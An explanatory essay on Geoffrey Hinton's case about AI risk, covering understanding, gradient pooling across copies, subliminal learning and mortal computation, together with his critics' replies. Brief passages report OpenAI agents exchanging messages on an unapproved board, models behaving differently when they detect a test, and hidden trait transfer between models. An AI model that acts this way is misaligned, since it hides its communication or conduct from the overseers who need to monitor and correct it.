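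Hinton grants that AI will bring large benefits, especially in medicine, and in 2023 he kept his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models. The benefits also matter to his argument, because all three conclusions assume that people will go on building better systems. He thinks they will, because the systems are so useful and because companies and countries compete. In 2023 he said that stopping might be rational but that expecting it was naive. By October 2026, according to Huxiu, he was also arguing that the risks were not a reason to refuse to use AI. Ma reports that he told the *Atlantic* the month before that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

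### AI that improves AI

In 2026 Hinton added a step to the argument that the early lectures lack. He said on *Firing Line* that researchers had until then made networks smarter by changing their structure and how they learn, but that AI had begun to do this work. He said AI writes nearly all the code at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and has made research there much faster. He used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but after talking to people inside the big companies, he thought it might come within a few years.

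This route to greater intelligence doesn't rely on pooling or on today's backpropagation, since a system that does good research could find a better learning algorithm. Its speed depends on how much each improvement shortens the time to the next. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months. If each later generation takes half as long as the last, any number of them fits into 24 months. If each takes 90 per cent as long, the limit is ten years. Hinton gave no such rate on the programme, and his shorter forecast relies partly on what insiders have told him, which outsiders can't check as they can the rest of his argument.

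He has also changed what he asks for. In his 2023 abstract, he wrote that the most urgent research question is how to ensure that digital superintelligences never want to take control. On *Firing Line*, he said that experts disagree about whether people will stay in charge, but that he believes they will not. He said the task is to make AI the kind of being people would be willing to share the planet with.

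That is also the position of *Smarter Than Us*, his book with the science journalist Patchen Barss, which Penguin will publish on 26 January 2027. According to the publisher's description, the 240-page book explains why people can't expect superintelligent machines to remain subservient, and argues that survival depends on making sure the machines care about human wellbeing. It opens with a letter from a mother whose teenage daughter was too frightened by Hinton's warnings to sleep. When Margaret Hoover, the host of *Firing Line*, asked what he wanted ordinary readers to do, Hinton said they could demand that governments regulate AI.

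## The opposing views, and whether chatbots understand

Hinton's critics reject different parts of his case, and some share his alarm even though they reject most of the science. After CBS broadcast his *60 Minutes* interview with Scott Pelley in October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus added his own replies to the transcript. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus concludes that Hinton is "wrong about some of the science, but right about what's at stake".

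Marcus's main objection is that much of chatbots' output is "a kind of unreliable mimicry". He doesn't see how a system with "such a loose grip on reality" can be all that intelligent.

The linguist Emily Bender makes a more fundamental objection. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words "without any reference to meaning". Bender and Alexander Koller had explained their reasoning a year earlier with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has no idea what to suggest, because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.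 Bender and Koller argue that more messages wouldn't help, because nothing on the cable connects the words to the things they refer to.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks people still learn in a better way than machines do. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) begins, "How could machines learn as efficiently as humans and animals?" A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because, LeCun argues, teenagers already have a model of how the world works, learned mostly by watching, and can foresee what happens if the car goes too fast round a bend. He thinks text contains too little information to build such a model, and supports this by comparing the data a small child and a chatbot take in. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but with a different design.

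Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind ImageNet, objects to basing policy on talk of extinction. In Firing Line's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), she tells Margaret Hoover that the wrong way to govern AI is "starting with hyperbole", by which she means promises of utopia as much as warnings about the end of humanity. She prefers to deal with particular uses. Early cars killed many people, and the country introduced seat belts and speed limits instead of shutting down Ford. This approach is sensible for harms that come one at a time, but seat belts were introduced after people had died, and Hinton worries about a mistake that would leave no chance to try again.

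When Hoover interviewed Hinton in November 2026, she presented a stronger version of Li's view, in which talk of extinction is also a distraction. According to Ifeng's translation, he responded by contrasting experts who had made sacrifices to warn the public with people who own AI companies and say there is nothing to worry about. His response hardly answers Li, who wants guardrails and told Hoover she had "a lot of concerns".

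According to Hoover's summary of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV holds that AI systems have no experiences, feelings, inner understanding or bodies, can't develop a moral conscience, and will remain fundamentally different from people however sophisticated they become. None of these claims limits what the machines can do, and the pope shares much of Hinton's concern. PBS News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says AI safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that he wants people to take seriously the fear that AI could go rogue. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes an October speech in which the pope said the decisive question about AI was "What purpose should it serve?"

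Some people accept Hinton's premises but think he is too hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Like Hinton, they start from the fact that developers train these systems rather than program them. They conclude that developers can't control the result well enough, because training rewards behaviour and the system may end up with goals that have little to do with what its makers wanted. Hinton thinks people might manage to make a superintelligence that cares about them, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no realistic prospect of that with present knowledge and want an international halt.

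Marcus and Bender's objection affects more of Hinton's argument than the other objections do. Hinton compares how much machines and people know, and that comparison is misleading if chatbots only repeat patterns of words.

### What the family-tree network learned

Hinton's favourite evidence on understanding is his tiny language model from 1985. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. Twelve words, such as "mother", "nephew" and "husband", describe how the people are related. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the right relative.

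A symbolic program would do this with explicit rules. The course lecture *Learning to predict the next word* gives an example: if Colin's father is James and his mother is Victoria, then James's wife is Victoria.

The network has nowhere to put such a rule. Its input layer has 24 units, one for each person, and another 12 for the relationships. To ask who Charlotte's mother is, the programmer switches on the unit for Charlotte and the unit for "mother". Every person is equally similar to every other in the input, so nothing there indicates that Charlotte is English or that Colin is her brother. The 24 person units feed into six units, whose activities form a six-number code for that person, and the relationship gets another six-number code. The two codes then pass through two more layers to 24 output units, again one per person. Hinton trained the weights by backpropagation.

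After 1,500 passes through the training examples, Hinton looked at the weights to see what the six units represented. One distinguished English people from Italians. Another represented a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third represented the branch of the family. The network developed the generation feature without being given it, because knowing a person's generation makes the answers easier to predict. None of the six units represented the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since a mother, for example, is always a woman.

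The network uses these features in place of the rules. Charlotte's code marks her as English and in the youngest generation, and her mother must be a woman one generation up. That leaves Victoria, Margaret and Jennifer, so the network has to use the remaining features to distinguish Charlotte's mother from her two aunts. Hinton called a step of this kind a "micro-inference". The same step helps answer many different questions, and it works for both families because the network gave each Italian nearly the same code as the English person in the same position.

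Hinton trained the network on 100 questions and kept back four to test it. Starting from one set of random weights it got all four right, and from another it got three. The four mattered because the network had 576 connections, enough to memorise the answers to the other 100. Simple association would also have failed on them, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer in training. Hinton now mentions 112 training examples, which seems to be a count of facts rather than questions. The two family trees contain 112 facts but only 104 questions, because some questions have more than one answer. Colin's two aunts, for example, are two facts but one question.

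Still, four questions are very few. cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, an undated re-run with somewhat different units and error measure, held out four facts at random in each of ten runs. The network got an average of 1.9 right, compared with about 0.2 for guessing, so it had clearly learned something general but was far from reliable.

In 1986 Hinton proposed describing a unit in his network by the set of people who activate it, which let him avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" what "old" means. By 2025, in his abstract for the University of Bristol, he was calling the large language models descended from that network "by far the best model we have of how people understand language".

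### Whether predicting words requires understanding

In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023), Hinton grants that chatbots only predict the next word, but argues that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". Marcus calls this false. He says a program with a large enough database can do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and repeating what came next. With enough Ancient Greek on file, he says, he could do the same without understanding Greek.

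Hinton was talking about predicting the next word "really accurately", so both men could be right so far. The question is how accurately a program can predict by looking things up. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, with ten sensible choices for each. There are then 10²⁰ possible sentences, and a store of a trillion would contain one in every hundred million. A program that relies on lookup will almost never find the exact sentence it needs, and has to use a similar one.

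But deciding which sentences are similar is most of the problem. In the family trees, "Colin's mother is Victoria" can be used to infer Charlotte's mother if the program has learned that Colin and Charlotte are siblings, which the input doesn't state. The network had to learn which people were alike and in what respects, and it developed the features by doing so. A database with a good enough measure of similarity would need something like these features, and it would then be doing much of what Hinton means by understanding. Marcus concedes that large language models "aren't just looking things up".

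Gary Marcus's reply shows that a good answer proves little if the training text contained it or something close to it. Pelley asked Google's chatbot Bard to write a story from the words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn", and the result left him speechless. Marcus was astonished that Pelley hadn't mentioned how famous the six words are. People often attribute them to Hemingway, and they had about 21 million Google hits. In *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the education researcher Stephen Downes wrote himself into the same transcript to defend Hinton. He points out that the six words were the prompt and Bard wrote the rest. That doesn't settle whether the rest was original, which the broadcast didn't look into.

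None of this answers Bender, because a network can represent the structure of a family perfectly without any contact with a mother or a child. On Hinton's theory, nothing is missing, because the meaning of a word is just a set of features and the ways they interact with the features of other words. Bender and Koller think meaning also requires a link to something outside language. Their argument has less force against models that also learn from images and video, which the octopus in their thought experiment never had.

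### The paint riddle

Hinton reported at EmTech in May 2023 that GPT-4 had answered his paint riddle by suggesting that the blue rooms be painted yellow, since yellow paint would fade to white within the two years he allowed. The GPT-4 answer that CBS broadcast in October was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. It also described painting the yellow rooms as a waste of resources.

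Both answers work. Both accounts may also be accurate, because a chatbot picks each word according to probabilities and can answer the same question differently on different days. Painting blue rooms yellow so that they turn white is a plan few people would think of, which suggests that the model had put the facts together. The October answer is weaker evidence of this, because any decorator would give it.

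CBS shows Hinton exclaiming "I didn't even think of that!" before Pelley describes GPT-4's warning that if Hinton painted the yellow rooms white, the colour might be off when the yellow faded. This is puzzling, since yellow paint under a white coat no longer matters. Perhaps the point was that fresh white might not match faded yellow elsewhere in the house, but that isn't clear from the programme.

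Marcus complains that Hinton and Pelley showed a success and ignored the failures that other researchers had collected. He is right that one riddle is weak evidence. A better test would be to change the facts, for instance by making the yellow paint take three years to fade, and see whether the chatbot's advice changed too.

### Marcus's errors and the proofs of 2026

In 2023, Marcus listed real failures by chatbots. One said that Liz Cheney had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House, by a vote that never took place. Another told Marcus that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. Chatbots also said that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. They could learn the relationship between Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Pfeiffer, in one direction but fail to infer it in the other.

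Marcus found the last one embarrassing because Hinton had written a classic paper on family relationships almost 40 years before. But the network in that 1986 paper had the same limitation. It could complete a fact only when given the first two terms, so it had to learn "Charlotte has mother Victoria" and "Victoria has daughter Charlotte" separately. Hinton wrote that he would have preferred a network that could start from any two terms, but it would have been bigger and slower to train.

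Downes replied to the list that people make mistakes too, and that early rule-based programs got their facts right and reasoned correctly without anyone saying they understood. So he and Marcus mean different things by "understanding". Downes thinks it depends on how a system processes information. Marcus won't say a system understands if it can't reliably solve basic problems, and he says an intelligent system should reliably be able to "adaptively and flexibly reason about things they haven't encountered before".

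By that standard, the 2023 errors are out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published AI-found algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a certain kind of logic problem must take to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Hinton told Hoover that most professional mathematicians now expect that within ten years AI will develop branches of mathematics that people can't understand.

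Nobody had found these solutions before, so no database contained them. The models surely combined techniques from papers they had trained on, but human mathematicians do that too. "Mimicry" is no longer a good description of the strongest systems, at least in mathematics. The results are less informative about reliability, because a proof checker can reject any number of bad proofs before it accepts a good one, and most everyday questions have no such check.

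They also do little to weaken Bender's argument. Mathematicians define their terms in text, so a system trained only on text is at less of a disadvantage in mathematics than in any other subject. Bender's octopus might have done very well if the islanders had talked about prime numbers.

Researchers can also look inside a model, as Hinton did in 1986. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines a much larger network. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. A system that had only stored the sentence would have no intermediate step to alter.

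The same researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and, in parallel, working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to. This gives both Hinton and Marcus some support, because the model could add but its account of how it added was imitation.

Most of Hinton's argument requires only a modest sense of "know", in which a system knows something if it has the information in its weights and can use it to answer new questions. Today's models know a great deal in that sense. Marcus thinks the danger of manipulation requires even less. He writes that current systems don't really understand Machiavelli, "but they don't have to, if they parrot ...".

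### Subjective experience

Hinton went further on *60 Minutes* and said that chatbots have experiences "in the same sense as people do". When then asked whether they were conscious, he said that they probably didn't have much self-awareness, "so, in that sense, I don't think they're conscious". Marcus thought this was a contradiction, because a system that had experiences in the same sense as people would have to be conscious. Downes replied that "in the same sense" doesn't mean "the same", and that he wouldn't call a fly conscious even though it has experiences through activity in its neurons. Hinton's answers are consistent if consciousness means self-awareness, because an animal could feel pain without any idea of itself. But many people use "conscious" to mean having any experience at all, and Marcus is right if the word is used that way.

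In a lecture at Queen's University in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, Hinton went further and argued that chatbots that handle images as well as text already have subjective experience. He usually argues this with a thought experiment. A chatbot with a camera and a robot arm points correctly at an object in front of it. Somebody secretly puts a prism over the lens, and the chatbot then points to one side. When told about the prism, it says that the object is really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to the side. Hinton says the chatbot is using the words "subjective experience" exactly as people do. In his view, they describe how the world would have to be for one's senses to be accurate, and don't refer to an inner theatre.

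This is a reasonable account of how people report illusions. The dispute is over whether it covers everything they mean by experience. Someone who thinks seeing red has a felt quality will say that the chatbot correctly reported a perceptual error, but that nobody has shown it feels anything.

His arguments from ordinary language have the same gap. In a 2023 interview carried by the public broadcaster OPB, he imagined a chatbot that keeps telling him about Beyoncé, which makes him realise that it thinks he is a teenage girl. He insisted that this was the normal meaning of "think". He pointed out to Hoover that AI scientists write in their papers that a model was aware of being tested, and said that this amounts to calling it conscious. But the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes having information available for reasoning and action from there being something it is like to have it. A model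 that behaves differently because it has detected a test is aware in the first sense, and scientists who call it aware are committed only to that.

Hinton fairly criticises people who are sure that machines aren't sentient but can't say what they mean by the word. His own confidence has the same problem, since he told Hoover that consciousness is a property of certain very complex computations but gave no way of telling which ones. He said he disagrees with the pope because the pope believes God created people, while he believes they evolved. But accepting evolution doesn't settle the question in Hinton's favour, because many people who accept it think that experience depends on having a living body, and evolution has so far produced minds only in things that have one.

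## Can copies of a network pool what they learn?

Hinton thinks the biggest advantage of digital intelligence is that many copies of a network can learn at once and pool what they learn. In *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, he calls this "the main feature that makes digital intelligence superior to biological intelligence". The claim is about how changes to weights travel between machines, so it doesn't depend on whether chatbots really understand. It is also the easiest part of his argument to check, because engineers train nearly all large models this way.

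### Averaging the gradients

Training on several machines begins with the same weights on each of them. Every machine takes a different portion of the data and uses backpropagation to compute a gradient. The machines then exchange their gradients and average them, entry by entry. Each copy makes the same update from the same average, so all of them are still identical when the next round begins. With n copies, whose gradients for one weight are g₁ to gₙ, the update is

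new w = old w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here is one round for three copies of a network that has only two weights, with a step size η of 0.1:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, all copies | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Gradient from copy A's data | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gradient from copy B's data | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gradient from copy C's data | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Average gradient | 0.3 | 0.1 |
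| New value, all copies | 0.47 | −0.21 |

If copy A had trained alone, its second weight would have risen to −0.18. Training on the other two copies' data would have lowered it, so after the exchange all three copies have −0.21. Hinton called this procedure "very democratic" on the Big Technology Podcast in 2026, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

The average is exactly the gradient that a single machine would have computed from all three portions of data. The copies are therefore more accurately described as one network trained on three machines than as three networks learning from one another.

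Hinton overstated how well copies share knowledge when he said at EmTech, as Brown reports, that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". If only one copy in 10,000 comes across some fact, averaging shrinks that copy's change to a ten-thousandth of its size. Programmers can compensate by taking bigger training steps, but only up to a point. A network learns a rare fact by coming across it many times, much as Hinton's doctor with 100 million patients would learn about a rare disease by seeing many cases of it.

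Averaging also requires that the second number in every copy's list refers to the same connection. Two brains have no such correspondence.

### Trillions of bits and a sentence

In June 2025 Hinton estimated the difference on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. He said digital copies transfer "trillions of bits a second", which makes them "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

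The digital figure can be reconstructed from a network with a trillion weights at 16 bits each, which sends 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in one exchange. One exchange every ten seconds (an interval chosen for illustration) comes to 1.6 trillion bits a second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured speech in 17 languages for *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019) and found an average of about 39 bits a second, somewhat higher than Hinton's figure for people. At that rate, one exchange would take about 13,000 years to say aloud. The digital rate is roughly 40 billion times the rate of speech, so "billions of times" is fair as a statement about bits.

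But most of the bits the copies exchange are not knowledge. Suppose the copies have just processed 17 million tokens between them. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so the text comes to about 270 million bits. The copies compute their gradients from this text and from weights they all have already, so the gradients can't add any information about the world beyond what the text contains. Yet the exchange is about 60,000 times as large as the text. The copies could send one another the text instead, but exchanging gradients saves each of them from repeating the others' calculations.

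By this measure, people are still far behind. A person would have to speak for 80 days without a pause to convey those 270 million bits, while the machines take ten seconds. The machines' advantage is about 700,000 to one, much less than billions to one.

Experiments also show that how much a model learns is only loosely related to how much data its machines exchange during training. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares ways of training a language model on two machines. It measures the results by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. One method sent 94 gigabytes and reached a perplexity of 35.35. Another sent 6.7 gigabytes, about a fourteenth as much, and reached nearly the same perplexity, 35.48.

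### What 10,000 copies gain

Hinton also said at EmTech that 10,000 copies "can see 10,000 times as much data as one agent could", according to the transcript paserbyp posted. He is right about the data, but the copies don't learn 10,000 times as fast.

A gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all the data. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) gives the standard result that the variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the number of examples in the batch. The typical error therefore falls only with the square root of that number, so 10,000 times as many examples make it 100 times smaller. Once the average gradient points in nearly the right direction, making it more accurate hardly helps, and the network still has to take its small steps one after another.

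The critical batch size is the largest batch that speeds up training without reducing how much the network learns from each token. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* using OLMo, a family of language models whose weights and training data are public. They took models saved at various points in training and trained each one for two billion more tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that did no worse than smaller ones, within a small tolerance. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The curve was similar for models with one billion and seven billion weights.

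Divided among 10,000 copies, 17 million tokens is about 1,700 tokens each, which is a few pages of text.

A formula from 2018, which Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes, shows what happens beyond that size:

(K/Kₘᵢₙ − 1) × (D/Dₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

To reach a given error, a network needs a minimum number of training steps, however large the batch, and a minimum number of tokens. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum of both. With ten times as many copies, each doing the same amount of work, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum number of tokens. With 10,000 times as many copies, training still takes only about half as many steps as at the critical batch size, and it uses 5,000 times as many tokens.

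The formula is only approximate. Schaipp points out that it makes a batch of one the most efficient, which isn't true of the usual training methods. In Schaipp's own formula, fitted to hundreds of training runs, the best batch size grows as the total amount of data raised to the power 0.57. On that estimate, a project with 10,000 times as much data should use batches about 184 times as large and take about 54 times as many steps. Bigger projects can therefore make good use of more copies, though not in proportion to the amount of data.

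The limit also depends on how the program turns gradients into updates. AdamW, the most common method, rescales each weight's change separately. Khona and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights and found that AdamW did worse beyond the critical size, while Muon and SOAP, which account for how a layer's weights are arranged, still worked well with batches of 100 million tokens. Many large models send each token through only a few of their parts, for example 8 out of 256. Most of the weights then process about 3 per cent of the batch, which makes large batches easier to handle.

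All of this limits how much time extra copies can save, not how much a network can eventually learn. In his abstract, Hinton says that sharing among copies "is why chatbots like GPT4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more" than a person. He is right that sharing is how developers get through so much text. Someone who read 16 hours a day for 70 years would read about 8 billion tokens. The NVIDIA researchers trained on up to 3 trillion, nearly 400 times as many, and no single machine could have finished that in a reasonable time.

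More data also has diminishing returns. In a formula Schaipp quotes from earlier work, 10,000 times as much data makes the part of the error caused by limited data only about 29 times smaller.

### Copies that drift apart

Averaging after every step requires very fast links between machines. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, needs far less communication. Several groups of machines start from the same weights, and each trains for a number of steps on its own data. The groups then average the changes in their weights. They use this average, plus some momentum from earlier rounds, to update the starting weights, and all begin again from the result.

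*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea behind DiLoCo to a method for learning from data that has to stay on people's own devices. DiLoCo exchanges information about H times less often than ordinary training, where H is the number of training steps between exchanges, and can match or beat it with the same amount of computing. Later versions are designed for much larger models; *DiLoCoX* (2025) is for those with more than 100 billion weights.

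The copies drift apart between exchanges, and a larger H makes them drift further. In the two-machine experiment, raising H from 128 to 512 cut the traffic from 94 to 23.6 gigabytes, but perplexity rose from 35.35 to 36.37.

A network with two weights shows why drift does harm. Suppose it multiplies its input first by a and then by b, and the right answer is four times the input. One copy ends up with a = 1 and b = 4, and another with a = 4 and b = 1. Both copies give the right answer, but averaging their weights gives a = 2.5 and b = 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25. If the second copy had drifted only as far as a = 1.1 and b = 3.64, the average would multiply the input by about 4.01. Drift causes the same kind of problem in a large network, where a unit that detects beaks in one copy may detect eyes in another.

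Researchers have also merged models after training each one separately on a task. In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took one pretrained image network, trained it further in many different ways, and averaged the resulting weights. The average was often more accurate than the best single model. The shared starting point had evidently kept the models close enough for averaging to work. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues merged networks that had started from different random weights by first reordering the units of one to match those of the other. This worked for wide networks on small image collections, but less well for narrow ones.

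Hinton's requirement that the copies be exactly the same is stricter than his argument needs. They can differ for hundreds of training steps if they keep returning to common weights, so data centres far apart can train one model together. None of these methods would work on two brains, since nobody can read out their synapses or match up their neurons.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another without exchanging any weights, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a "student" model on these numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it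 sometimes answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Cloud's team attributed this to the models' shared starting point. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly alters the numbers it generates. If the student starts with the same weights, the easiest way for it to reproduce those numbers is to change in the same direction as the teacher, which also makes it favour cats. The team found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, which is consistent with Hinton's view that sharing works best between copies.

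Newer results cast doubt on that explanation but leave the cause unsettled. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a preference could pass from teacher to student even when the two differed in starting weights, training text, the order of that text, size or architecture, at least in models that had not yet had chatbot training. The LoRA paper, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that reduces the computation needed to train a model further by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the old ones unchanged.

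*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's. This complicates Hinton's argument, because faster sharing spreads faults as well as knowledge, and developers may not know what one model is passing to another even when they have read all the data.

### What chatbots learn in use

Developers do this pooling while they train a model. After release, its weights have mostly stayed fixed. If one user corrects a chatbot's mistake, the correction does not change the copy that answers another user a minute later. Brown's report of EmTech says that models "are able to continue learning and easily share knowledge", which a reader could easily take as a description of the chatbots people use every day.

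According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), companies in March 2026 normally deploy a model as "a static artifact", and the model "gains nothing" from the tasks it encounters. A chatbot can use a correction for the rest of the conversation because the correction is part of the text it is reading, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement disappears once that text is gone. A company can save conversations and train its next model on them, so copies do in a sense learn from one another's users, but with a delay of months.

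There are good reasons not to update a released model constantly. One is that training on new material can damage what the network learned before. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton thinks his own methods make this forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), another problem is more expensive than the computing, because safety reviews, benchmark results and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and any update makes them out of date.

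A chatbot that learned separately for each user would also run into the hardware problem that rules out fast weights. Hinton raised the problem again on a panel at CBMM, a centre for research on brains and machines at MIT.

By late 2026 researchers had several working systems for learning after release. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent's weights while it is in use, and stores its past attempts so that it can learn from each one more than once. On the test task, the agent applied lessons to later situations better, and forgot less, than when the lessons were left in its text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and stores the lessons outside the network. But these are research projects, and in June *Position* (2026) was still arguing that deployed systems should learn from the feedback they receive. Continual learning had not yet made Hinton's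 "all the others know it" true of ordinary chatbots.

Copies in use can share information through text. On StarTalk, according to The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton praised a Microsoft system in which copies of one model play different roles and discuss a diagnosis. In July 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found OpenAI agents exchanging messages on a board nobody had approved. Such exchanges are much faster than human conversation, but they still rely on sentences, which Hinton says hold people back.

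### People pool knowledge too

A natural objection is that people have pooled knowledge for thousands of years through speech, books and schools. Nobody has to rediscover calculus, and a doctor who has never seen a rare disease can look it up.

An audience member raised a version of this objection to the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*. Sohl-Dickstein had said that training a large model now takes about as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and the audience member suggested multiplying the brain's figure by 8 billion people. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a person may not benefit from those other people any more than a machine does. This is a good answer when comparing one model with one person, because language models learn from what people have written. Both therefore have access to human culture, and the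 model takes in far more of it.

It is less convincing against Hinton, who compares thousands of copies with a single person. It is more natural to compare the copies with a whole society, in which no one needs to know everything because people can ask others who know what they don't. Culture also passes on conclusions instead of raw experience. Newton's second law fits in a short sentence, so a student who learns it gets the benefit of centuries of work from a few dozen bits.

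A network trained on every field can still connect facts from two specialisms when no specialist knows both, which no society can do. This ability is the main strength of Hinton's example of the doctor. But constant averaging also removes disagreement, a drawback he doesn't mention. People can hold on to an unpopular idea for decades. Hinton did so himself in Edinburgh, where averaging the department's opinions would have quickly ended his project. Developers can preserve that variety by training several models separately, but those models would then have to share what they learn in words, as people do.

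## Are digital minds immortal?

The separation of software from hardware, which lets copies pool what they learn, also lets a network outlive its machine. Hinton states this most carefully in the University of Bristol abstract, where he says digital beings can survive the total destruction of their hardware "so long as the connection strengths are stored somewhere". At EmTech, Brown reports, he added that somebody has to find other hardware that can run the same instructions. By January 2026 he was calling this resurrection. According to Stellar Moments, he told an audience at Queen's University that many churches claim to do it, "but we can actually do it".

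"Restorable" would be a more accurate word than "immortal." "Immortal" normally means unable to die, and a model can die if someone erases every copy of its weights.

### Mortal computation and its energy savings

Hinton set out the idea of mortal computation in his December 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes the central passage, where Hinton writes that the values learned on an analog device "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Digital models avoid this problem through the instruction set, a fixed list of operations that every chip in a family can perform. Programs rely only on that list, so engineers can change all the hardware underneath.

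The reason to give up immortality is to save energy. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers digitally takes roughly 256 one-bit operations (16 × 16), while an analog circuit multiplies in a single physical step. Digital chips also have to fetch the numbers from memory, and Ororbia and Friston (2023) say in *Mortal Computation* that moving data between separate memory chips and a processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. A brain avoids this because its synapses both store and use what it has learned. A digital chip can get part of this saving without giving up immortality, by having memory right next to its processing circuits.

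A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre, the scale of the largest AI sites, uses as much power as 50 million brains. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, according to Ororbia and Friston. That would power about 105 brains for 70 years.

These comparisons make digital computing look worse than it is. Developers trained GPT-3 once and could then run any number of copies, but every child has to learn from scratch. Data centres also use less power in total than human brains. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, and most of that was not for AI. Eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts. According to TMTPost, Hinton thinks digital intelligence would surpass biological intelligence if energy costs were not a constraint, and so far developers have been willing to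 pay those costs.

### Passing knowledge on by distillation

Without weights to copy, mortal machines would have to rely on distillation. The "student" network receives the same inputs as the "teacher" and adjusts its weights until its outputs match. If the teacher gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces

error = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

For a given teacher, this is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

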